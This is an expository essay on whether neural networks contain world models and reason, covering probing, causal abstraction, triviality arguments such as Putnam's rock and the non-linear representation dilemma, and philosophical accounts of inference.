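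To check that the model is learned, we test whether a linear function could compute the position from the steps themselves. Walks of two steps show that it could not. Two forward steps lead to cell 2, two backward steps lead to cell 3, and one of each leads to cell 0 in either order. A linear function adds a fixed contribution for each step, so its average result for the first two walks must equal its average result for the two mixed walks. But the codes for cells 2 and 3 average to (0, 0, ½, ½, 0), while the code for cell 0 is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The network must therefore have computed the position. If the input had listed the cells visited instead of the steps, a linear function could have read the position from the last entry, and the model would not be learned.

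The model is also emergent, because an answer of "no" leaves four possible cells for the counter. If the network's task were to name the counter's cell, the output would reveal the position and the model would fail this condition.

To test whether the model is causal, a researcher could edit the hidden state so that *g* reads cell 4 instead of cell 2. The answer should change from "no" to "yes". An edit from cell 1 to cell 2 is harder to interpret, because the answer should stay "no" but would also stay "no" if the edited part of the state had no effect on it. If the network carries its hidden state from step to step, the researcher can feed it two more +1 steps. Without the edit, the counter would move from cell 1 to cell 3. With the edit, it would move from cell 2 to cell 4, so the answer should now be "yes".

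Finally, a network trained on walks of up to 20 steps might fail to track the counter on longer ones. It would then have a local model that covered only short walks.

### Judging a model by its behaviour

The two extra steps reveal a difference between cells 1 and 2 that the network's immediate answer does not. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built a purely behavioural criterion on the same idea. They consider worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them, known as deterministic finite automata. Examples include the ring, many board games and the streets of a city. A model recovers such a world if, after every history *s* that leads to a state *q*,

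*L*ᵐ(*s*) = *L*ᵂ(*q*)

Here *L*ᵐ(*s*) is the set of continuations that the model allows after *s*, and *L*ᵂ(*q*) is the set that the world allows from *q*. The model must therefore allow the same continuations after any two histories that lead to the same state. The same principle applies to the ring network, although it gives answers rather than continuations. Four forward steps and one backward step both lead to cell 4, so if the same steps follow either one, the network should give the same answer.

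Checking only whether a program's next move is legal can be very misleading. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, would still make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

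They therefore use two kinds of score. Compression measures whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Distinction measures whether the model finds the continuations that are valid after one history but not after another that leads to a different state.

They computed these scores for networks they had trained to produce taxi routes in Manhattan, as sequences of directions such as "east" and "north" between a given origin and destination. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. The table gives the results. A perfect model would score 1 on both compression and distinction. For the last column, the researchers gave each turn a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

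| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest way on 97 per cent of new trips. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed maps from the networks' routes, the maps had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors alone do not explain this, because a map reconstructed from correct routes with errors added at the same rate was much closer to Manhattan's real street map.

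The two definitions give different results for these networks. A linear probe can read the current intersection from their internal states more than 90 per cent of the time, so they come close to satisfying Li and colleagues' basic equation, but they fail Vafa and colleagues' test. A program that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe by looking it up in a table would pass Vafa and colleagues' test, because its behaviour is perfect. It would not meet Li and colleagues' definition, and they think it would be unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

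The disagreement over the taxi networks may be smaller than it looks. If the networks don't use the information the probe reads, they also fail Li and colleagues' causal condition. The distinction score is somewhat unfair to a network that learned from shortest routes. A driver who knew every street but considered only sensible turns would score badly, because many legal turns are pointless. Compression and detours are fairer tests, because a sensible driver should make the same plans at the same corner however they got there, and should cope with a wrong turn, as the map robot copes with a closed street.

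Vafa and colleagues also gave language models logic puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further statements after each set. GPT-4 is an old model, so this is weak evidence about current ones. The method also requires someone to specify the true automaton, which is possible for a street grid but not for most of what people talk about.

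### Do capable agents need a model?

A proof that any sufficiently capable system must have a model would simplify matters. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims to prove this for regulators, which keep outcomes steady despite disturbances. A cow's brain, for example, regulates its blood temperature. The paper calls a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how much they vary.

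An optimal regulator never responds to the same state of the system in ways that lead to different outcomes. If it did, it could reduce the variety of outcomes by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall. Any remaining variation in its responses to a state doesn't affect the outcome, so a simpler regulator leaves it out. The actions *R* of the simplest optimal regulator are therefore a function of the system's state *S*, written *R* = *h*(*S*).

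The theorem means only this by "model", so a regulator that did the same thing in every state would qualify. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) says that the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He adds that the proof assumes the regulator already has perfect information about the system's state, so it doesn't have to reconstruct that state.

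In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a more general replacement for the original good regulator theorem. Whenever an agent succeeds at regulating something, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment, updated as new information arrives. But these beliefs may be trivial, another observer might attribute different ones, and the theorem does not show that the agent has a model independently of an observer. The paper presents the result as part of an effort to formalise Dennett's intentional stance.

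Wentworth describes conditions under which an optimal agent needs an internal model. The agent receives information before it knows its task, and has to store as little of it as possible. The possible tasks are so varied that any difference in the probabilities of the system's states would matter for at least one of them. The smallest memory that still allows optimal decisions is then equivalent to the probabilities of those states given the information received. Similarly, a delivery robot that explores a district on Monday and gets its addresses on Tuesday has to remember all the streets if it might be sent anywhere in the district.

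*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger theorem, which shows that an agent's choices can reveal what it must have learned about its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a simple example with five positions in a row. An agent in the middle can try to move left or right, but a move sometimes fails and leaves it where it is. From either end, another move in the same direction takes it back to the middle. Suppose its goal is to reach one of the ends and then return to the middle on the next move. It should head for the end where the return move is more likely to work, so its choice reveals which end that is.

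Richens and colleagues use harder choices to estimate the probabilities themselves. Suppose a robot has to try a sticky door 100 times and must choose beforehand whether its goal is for the door to open at most *r* times or more than *r* times. As *r* increases, the robot should switch from "more than *r*" to "at most *r*". If it switches when *r* is about 30, the door probably opens about 30 per cent of the time.

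The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state, it is possible to get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. The agent must be able to pursue any goal made up of at most *n* steps, with at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance of success. Let *P* be the probability that a certain action takes the environment from one state to another. An estimate *P̂* that uses only the agent's choices then satisfies

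|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

If *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when *n* is 101 and about 0.024 when *n* is 1,001. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about their environments. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though their agents failed completely at some goals.

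They also prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues assumed that agents see their whole environment and never choose at random. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, though the estimates for randomising agents are less accurate.

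The theorem shows that the agent's policy, the rule that determines its action for each history and goal, contains information about the environment. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem does not show that the agent uses this information to plan. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem, though in all but the smallest environments it would be as impossible to build as Block's machine. The theorem also doesn't establish that a simple function could read the model from one internal state, as Li and colleagues require. Recovering the model involves giving the agent many different goals and comparing its choices.

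### Maps and simulators

"World model" commonly means either something that predicts the results of actions, as Richens and colleagues use it, or something that encodes the current state, as Li and colleagues do. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives a typical predictive definition, whose central part is *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), the probability of the next state given the current state and an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that people also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) says the phrase often names "an ambition more than a well-specified object".

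Li and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out the ability to simulate the results of actions, and they hope others will extend it. The omission matters because a network that represented only its current location and the lengths of the streets could satisfy all the conditions and still be unable to plan a detour.

A natural extension would add a rule *T* that updates the model for each action *a*. If *z* is the internal state before the action and *z*′ the state after it, the extended definition would require

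*g*(*z*′) = *T*(*g*(*z*), *a*)

On the ring, *T* adds the step to the position and goes back to 0 after 4. But a network could satisfy this equation and still update the position only when it read an actual step. To simulate, it would also have to apply the rule to steps that nobody had taken, and keep the results separate from the counter's real position. The ring task does not require this. Even when asked whether the next +1 step would reach cell 0, the network can answer by recognising cell 4, without simulating the step.

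## Why do formal definitions of representation apply too easily?

Formal definitions of representation apply too easily because they rely on a mapping between a system's states and what those states stand for, and if any mapping is allowed, almost any system has one. Li and colleagues blocked this by allowing only simple functions, but they did not show that networks store information in a way that simple functions can read. Philosophers call this the triviality problem, and they raised it about rocks and walls decades before researchers encountered it in neural networks.

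### A rock that runs any program

Searle argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall has the same formal structure as the program. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

Hilary Putnam published a detailed proof of a similar claim in 1988, after turning against the computational theory of mind he had helped to found. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the steps. The proof compares a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 with a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because the gravity and radiation that reach it keep changing. If *s*₁ is the rock's state during the first minute, *s*₂ its state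 during the second, and so on up to *s*₇, we can define *a* as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and *b* as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆". The rock then passes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a* as the machine passes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

The same method works for any machine that runs without input. Someone could match the rock's minutes to the steps the map robot takes to add 200 metres to 300, and conclude that the rock had calculated the length of a route. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* makes the trick easier to see by replacing the rock with a list of whole numbers. It matches step 1 of the computation to the number 1, step 2 to the number 2, and so on. The mapping only lists the steps, so whoever wrote it had to know the computation already.

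Searle accepted that a tighter definition of computation could probably keep walls from counting as computers. He thought this would not help, because physics alone does not make a voltage or a molecule a 0 or a 1. Somebody has to treat it as one.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers answered that a system implements a machine only if it would also behave correctly in situations that did not arise. Putnam's mapping covers only one run of the machine. If a cloud had passed over the rock at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that the mapping does not include. The machine may also have states that it didn't visit during that run, such as a state C that always leads to D, and the mapping gives these no counterpart in the rock.

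Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied with a weaker claim, that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as the machine. Chalmers had already granted something close to this. They disagree about whether unvisited states matter. For reasoning they clearly do, since the two delivery robots drive the same route on an ordinary morning but only one would find a way round a closed street.

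Chalmers then showed that his own reply was too weak. Suppose a system contains a clock, which always runs through the same series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock's states can stand for the run that starts in A when the dial is at 1, and for the run that starts in C when the dial is at 2. Every transition in the machine's table has a reliable counterpart, so a clock with a dial implements every machine that takes no input.

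Adding inputs excludes the clock, because a machine with inputs has to respond differently to different ones. But a system with a dial and a log of every input it has received still counts as implementing the machine, provided it gives the right outputs. Each history of inputs leaves the log in a different state, and the mapping can assign that state to whatever state the machine would have reached. Chalmers gives the example of two programs that answer 0 to every number, one of which first tests whether the number is prime. With a log and a dial attached, the program that skips the test would count as implementing the one that performs it.

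Chalmers's solution was to divide the machine's state into several components, each corresponding to a separate region of the physical system. The regions must affect one another as the machine's table specifies, for every combination of component states. A fake implementation could satisfy this only if every part recorded the history of all the parts. With three parts, it would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. No rock or wall can do that, although Chalmers admitted that his definition would still wrongly include such a system if one existed.

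He was also unsure about requiring separate regions, because ordinary computers move data around in memory. But some such condition is necessary, because if a mapping could define each "part" by the state of the whole system, requiring the system to have parts would not exclude any system.

### How causal abstraction works

Neural networks rarely meet the condition about separate regions, because training usually spreads a piece of information over many neurons, and each neuron helps to store several pieces. To test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers therefore use a more flexible method called causal abstraction. They compare the effects of changing the network with the effects of changing the algorithm.

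A common test case is a puzzle about four objects, split into a left pair and a right pair. The correct output is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm finds whether the objects in each pair are the "same" or "different", then compares the left answer with the right answer. Given star, star, moon, sun, the left answer is "same" and the right answer is "different", so the output is "no". Given star, moon, sun, sun, the left answer is "different". If a researcher runs the algorithm on the first puzzle but swaps in the left answer from the second, both answers are "different" and the output becomes "yes".

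The researcher then does the same to the network. She runs it on both puzzles, replaces the activations that supposedly hold the left answer in the first run with the corresponding activations from the second, and lets the first run finish. If the network now outputs "yes", it has matched the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

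The difficulty is finding the right activations. Suppose *u* is 1 if the left pair is the same and −1 if it is different, and *v* does the same for the right pair. A layer has two neurons, which store *u* + *v* and *u* − *v*, so they hold 0 and 2 for the first puzzle and 0 and −2 for the second. Swapping the first neuron's value changes nothing, and swapping the second's changes both answers at once. But the researcher can recover *u* as half the sum of the two values and *v* as half their difference, swap *u* alone, and convert back, which leaves −2 and 0 in the neurons for the first puzzle.

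In general, she chooses a reversible function *φ*, called an alignment map, that turns the activations *h* into new coordinates. The edited activations are

*h*′ = *φ*⁻¹(swap(*φ*(*h*₁), *φ*(*h*₂)))

where *h*₁ comes from the run she is editing, *h*₂ from the other run, and "swap" replaces only the coordinates assigned to the variable in question. A computer can find a good *φ* automatically by adjusting it until the network matches the algorithm as often as possible.

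In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report that in a network trained on the four-object puzzle, no grouping of neurons matched the algorithm, but a rotation of one layer's activations did. They add that if we already know what a network's inputs and outputs stand for, we can use the algorithm to work out what the states in between stand for. The state that corresponds to the left answer, for example, represents that the first two objects are the same. This is a sensible way to assign content, but if a network implements too many algorithms, it also represents too many things.

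### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this happens if *φ* can be any reversible function. A network that solves a task then implements every algorithm for that task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if an endless one, as possible texts do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
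- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are all plausible for a language model. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that an untrained network of the usual design almost certainly meets the second, if we ignore rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

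Roughly, the theorem holds because the activations identify the input. A complicated enough map can in effect recover the input from them, compute the algorithm's variables, and after the swap choose activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. As with Chalmers's input log, a system that gives the right answers and retains its input then counts as having reached those answers by whatever method one chooses. Geiger and colleagues note the connection with Putnam's and Searle's triviality arguments and consider the theorem an even stronger one.

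A map might exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues searched for one. They gave language models sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. The models had from 31 million to 410 million weights, and only those with 160 million or more had learned the task.

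With a powerful non-linear map, the models matched the algorithm on 100 per cent of swaps before any training, when their weights were still random numbers. An untrained model can't do the task, so its apparent representation of who gave the mango to whom must have come from the map. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but in practice a high match didn't require this. On the four-object puzzle, the most complex map reached more than 80 per cent with an untrained three-layer network.

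The largest model began to get the names right after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training, so its accuracy showed nothing about what the model had learned. The simpler maps were more informative. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model. Training seems to have put the information into a form that simpler and simpler maps could extract.

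One algorithm for the four-object puzzle copies the first object into a variable and works out everything else at the end. No map that Sutter and colleagues tried for this algorithm got much above 50 per cent accuracy, which is about as good as guessing. They suspect that their maps were not powerful enough, since the activations do seem to identify the first object.

### Calling the text a world

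An even simpler choice of mapping makes every language model a world model. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, uses the predictive definition of a world model, with the text so far as the state *s* and the choice of the next token as the action *a*. The rule for getting from one state to the next is then

*T*(*s*, *a*) = *s* followed by *a*

Adding "mat" to "The cat sat on the" gives "The cat sat on the mat." Dubois concludes that language models are a special case of world models and that the common contrast between the two is a mistake.

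The conclusion follows from Dubois's definitions, but it doesn't show whether language models represent the world. The rule would be the same for an untrained model, or for a program that picks words by rolling dice, because it describes only how text gets longer. Dubois concedes that the transition is trivial and that everything interesting lies in how the model chooses the next token. His framing can't predict that language models will develop internal representations of the world, as he says it does, because it fits the dice program equally well. The experiments he cites on the internal workings of trained networks are relevant evidence, but they would be just as relevant without his framing.

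### Allowing only linear maps

The most popular way to avoid triviality is to allow only linear maps, such as the one that recovered *u* and *v*. This assumes that a network stores each feature as a direction, or a small set of directions, in the space of its activations (the linear representation hypothesis). A stricter hypothesis is that each feature has its own neurons, and a looser one is that networks can store features in any form.

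There is good reason to expect linear storage, because each layer begins by adding up activations with fixed weights, which makes a feature stored along a direction easy for later layers to use. Researchers have found such directions for sentiment, arithmetic, grammar and much else. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a variable non-linearly and uses it, although some features take up several dimensions. But small networks can store and use variables non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues trained some to repeat sequences of symbols and found that a vector's direction recorded the symbol and its length recorded the symbol's position.

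Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear storage is stronger than this, and they point out that a method that assumes linear storage cannot test whether storage is linear. They were inclined to trust the linear map in their experiment because its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance, but they could not formally explain why that should count in its favour.

Linear maps can also find features that the network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in the normal way. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose this neuron's value is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Suppose also that another direction in the same layer controls the verb. Its value is −0.5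 for both subjects, which gives "is", while positive values give "are". The activations are then (−1, −0.5) for the man and (1, −0.5) for the woman.

Suppose we now choose a coordinate halfway between the two directions and replace its value in the man's sentence with its value from the woman's. This adds 1 to both numbers and gives (0, 0.5), so the model writes "are". A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the model makes verbs plural when the subject is a woman. The swap changed the verb because the map used a difference along one direction to move the activations along the other.

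The same thing happened in a real model with a billion weights and no added neuron, and also with an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and it might do so by recording whether to carry a one. Researchers found no such variable using rotations, but they did using a slightly more flexible linear map. Replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, should change the model's answer from 91 to 81, and swaps like this often worked. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't add that way, though it isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes make up for damage. An accurate intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a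 network uses a feature, even if the map is linear.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

Researchers had a similar worry about probes. If a probe reads parts of speech from a network's activations, it may have memorised that "walk" is usually a verb, without using anything the network worked out about the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second job. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

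selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that accurately predicts both real linguistic labels and labels assigned to words at random may simply be good at memorising. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy, meaning that their accuracy fell further when the labels were random.

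Control tasks remain in use. *Refit the Probe* (2026) probed networks trained on parity, where the answer depends on whether a count is odd or even. Probes trained on the real labels scored at least 99.97 per cent, while those trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50 per cent, a gap that memorisation cannot explain.

The method assumes that a network stores nothing that would help with random labels, so any success on them comes from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case that casts doubt on this. Its probe, which prompts the language model itself, scored 74 per cent on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

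Control tasks can also miss a probe that calculates the answer itself. Random labels follow no rule, so they only reveal probes that memorise. Suppose a network stored the digits of two numbers but never added them. A probe might learn to add them and still fail on random labels, so its selectivity would be high even though the network never computed the sum.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one helps here. If a probe or map works as well on random weights, its success is not evidence of what training achieved. Sutter and colleagues found that their most powerful maps did work as well on random weights. An untrained network is a useful baseline because it scrambles its input but keeps the information, so it shows how much a method can extract from the input alone. Li and colleagues' condition that a model be "learned" serves a similar purpose, but the comparison is with the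 network's raw input.

The comparison assumes that training stores information in a form that random weights do not produce by chance. This is reasonable, but a difference between the trained and random networks shows only that training changed something. The comparison would probably not rule out the false link between women and plural verbs, because training gave the model its separate directions for gender and number.

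### Weighing complexity against accuracy

Researchers can allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) does this for probes. The score is the length of the message needed to send the correct labels for a set of sentences to someone who already has the network's activations. The message can consist of a probe and corrections for its mistakes. A more complex probe makes fewer mistakes but takes longer to describe. Random labels need a long message even if a large enough probe can memorise them all.

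This approach assumes that the information a network uses is easy to read from its activations, but not that it is stored linearly. It fits Sutter and colleagues' finding that simpler and simpler maps were enough as training proceeded. But they found no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. If a linear map matches the algorithm 80 per cent of the time and a four-layer map 98 per cent, the linear map may have missed part of how the network stores the variable, or the four-layer map may have supplied something the network doesn't store. We can't tell which from the two numbers alone. A description length combines them into a single score, but that score depends on which probes the researcher finds easy to describe.

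### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the trivial result. In their view, a network does implement every algorithm that we can find in it using some map, but most of these facts explain nothing. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in cases that nobody used to find the map. Suppose a child solves the four-object puzzle with two shapes and two faces, and we think she does it by comparing a left answer with a right one. If we are right, she should also solve it when up and down arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, she was not representing sameness in general.

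The powerful maps do badly on this test. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy collapsed. By contrast, a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, described by Geiger and colleagues, used only linear maps to locate the variables in a model's method. The researchers could then predict how the model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

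Testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough. The maps in *Parasite Features* worked on sentences and sums that the researchers had kept out of training, so the test has to change something that should not matter if the network works as claimed. The test also assumes that the network uses one method across all these cases. A network that relies on many separate local rules would fail even if each rule involved genuine representations. Despite these limits, this is the most convincing of the remedies, because it applies Chalmers's requirement for the rock to a network, that the mapping must still hold in situations its author had not seen when making it.

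## When does a sequence of internal states count as reasoning?

On most accounts, a sequence of internal states counts as reasoning only if the states represent something and later ones arise from earlier ones because of how their contents bear on one another, not by association. Philosophers disagree about what more is needed. The strictest require a thinker who takes the premises to support the conclusion, while the most lenient count an animal's use of a rule of thumb as reasoning. Computer scientists have also proposed formal definitions based on search, stable outputs or the exact application of rules.

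A standard example of reasoning is modus ponens, the rule that lets us conclude "q" from "if p, then q" and "p". For example, from "if it rained last night, the streets are wet" and "it rained last night", we can conclude that the streets are wet. But a system could reach this conclusion without applying the rule. Rain and wet streets occur together in experience and in text, so a thought of one may trigger a thought of the other.

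Invented words remove the shortcut of relying on association. Suppose the rule is that if the wug is torping, the glips are flarn. Once we learn that the wug is torping, we can apply the rule and conclude that the glips are flarn, even though we don't associate wugs with glips. The rule works in only one direction. If we learn only that the glips are flarn, we can't conclude that the wug is torping, because something else may have made them flarn.

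### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, holds that a person infers a conclusion only if they take their premises to support it and draw it for that reason. He calls this the Taking Condition. In his example, someone wakes up, remembers that it rained, concludes that the streets are wet and chooses their shoes accordingly. He considers this inference a conscious, voluntary act, even though it is quick and almost automatic.

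The condition excludes trains of thought that depend on content but are not reasoning. Boghossian imagines a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", then thinks "But there is so much suffering in the world". His second thought depends on the content of the first, but he doesn't treat his fun as evidence of suffering.

In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), Boghossian considered a range of things that people call inference and accepted only the human cases, such as a child playing hide-and-seek who sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree and concludes that Jill must be hiding behind a different one. He excluded animals, the unconscious processing in our visual system, and machines. He was interested in inference for which we can hold a thinker responsible, and he argued that responsibility requires control. When a machine reasons badly, we blame at most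 its designers, builders or users.

One of the main objections comes from a regress that Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895. If I have to accept that my premises support my conclusion before I can draw it, then getting from that acceptance to the conclusion looks like another inference, which would require a further acceptance, and so on forever. Boghossian replies with the example of a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. Her general intention guides each shot without a further inference. He says that people who seem to infer without considering whether their premises support the conclusion, as in the rain example, tacitly take the premises to support it.

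This is a reasonable answer to the regress, but it makes the exclusion of machines harder to defend. If a tacit state can guide a conclusion without being a conscious thought, a machine might have one too. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) trained probes that could detect from a language model's activations whether reasoning was valid, although a correct final answer could override this information. This is far from showing that the model takes premises to support conclusions, but it suggests that researchers could look for something similar.

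Other philosophers would weaken or abandon the taking condition. Wright (2012) replied to Boghossian that it should be abandoned. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily think they gain by inference. Melis (2026), in *The study of inference in philosophy and comparative psychology*, draws partly on research on reasoning to outline an unreflective way of taking premises to support a conclusion.

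Boghossian says he chose a notion of inference that suits the theory of knowledge, and he grants that a less demanding account may cover what people call inference in animals and machines. His own account is not much help in deciding whether a machine's internal states amount to reasoning, because it excludes machines on grounds of responsibility, regardless of what happens inside them.

### Rules built into the mind

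Suppose you are so absorbed in a book that you don't consciously notice your front door opening and closing. A moment later, you find yourself believing that your roommate is home. She is rarely there, and your landlord is the one who usually comes in, but you know he is abroad. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, argue that you probably inferred that it was her, because mere association would have suggested the landlord.

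They call the simplest kind of inference a bare inferential transition. A system makes one when it moves from state A to state B under three conditions:

- A and B have a structure like that of a sentence, with parts that combine in a definite way.
- The system has a built-in rule that applies to A and produces B because of their structures, whatever else they are about.
- Nothing else intervenes to cause the move.

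A rule is built in if the system follows it whenever it applies, unless something at a lower level, such as a memory limit or a blow to the head, prevents it. The system does not have to store the rule as a further premise, so Carroll's regress never starts. It does not have to be conscious of the rule either.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a 2012 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues as evidence that people make such transitions unconsciously. Participants saw a sentence of the form "If p then q" for two and a half seconds. The researchers then flashed "p" for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to be noticed, and this made "q" easier to process. Flashing "q" did not make "p" easier to process. An association between the two should have worked in both directions, so the participants were apparently applying modus ponens.

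On this view, even a bare inferential transition involves taking the premises, at least implicitly, to support the conclusion. If the person is also disposed to endorse the step, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call it a rich inferential transition, which is closer to what Boghossian describes.

Their account allows for unconscious reasoning in people, and for reasoning by a theorem-proving program if its formulas count as representations. But it excludes inferences that depend on the meanings of particular words. To infer that apples are coloured from the fact that they are red, a thinker must also use the premise that red things are coloured. Otherwise the step is only an association, and extinction should be able to break it, as it can break the link between lutefisk and nausea. The robot with a map probably wouldn't count as reasoning either, because it works out its detour by adding lengths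 and not by a rule of logic. This seems too strict for a general definition of thinking, since the detour depends on what the robot's map entries represent about the streets as clearly as any conclusion depends on its premises.

### Steps that work whatever the content

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes content-specific from non-content-specific steps, a contrast that does not depend on logic. A step is content-specific if it tends to give correct results only because of the particular things it is about. For example, someone may go straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" because they have learned to connect dogs with barking. The step is reliable, but it cannot be applied to parrots. A step is non-content-specific if the same procedure works for any content. A system that can get from "All men are mortal" and "Socrates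 is a man" to "Socrates is mortal" should be able to do the same with "All meerkats are skittish" and "Oleg is a meerkat", or with made-up terms such as "wug" and "glip".

The map robot passes this test, because it adds any two street lengths in the same way. Block's lookup machine fails it, because each of its replies depends on a separate stored conversation. Shea explains that this matters in practice because a system that relies on content-specific steps needs a separate disposition for each situation it might meet. If the right response depends on a series of past events, the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the length of the series. A system that stores its memories and applies general procedures to them can avoid needing a disposition for each situation, although searching a large memory takes time.

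Shea applies his contrast to the patterns of activation that represent things, because every neural network would pass if he applied it to the computer's arithmetic. A computer adds and multiplies in the same way whatever the numbers stand for. To use the contrast, a researcher must therefore first identify the patterns that represent things, which brings back the problem of choosing a mapping.

Shea does not use the contrast to mark the limits of reasoning, since he calls the step from Fido being a dog to Fido barking an inference. He thinks human concepts are useful because they take part in both kinds of step. Millière and Buckner treat the contrast as one way of separating inference from association. They also point out that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable. Content can evidently interfere with a person's use of a general rule,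 so a system that does worse on some contents than others may still have the rule.

### A lower bound for animals

In 2019, Cameron Buckner proposed a minimum standard for inference. As Millière and Buckner describe it, an animal can make a practical inference without sentences or logic by judging how similar a situation is to others, using something like a mental map or model, and following rules of thumb that suit its environment. Cases like that of the lions in one African reserve led Buckner to this proposal. Lions do not usually hunt giraffes, which can crush a lion's skull with a kick, but these lions have reportedly learned that a giraffe in a sandy river bed may get stuck or trip, and they treat giraffes there as prey.

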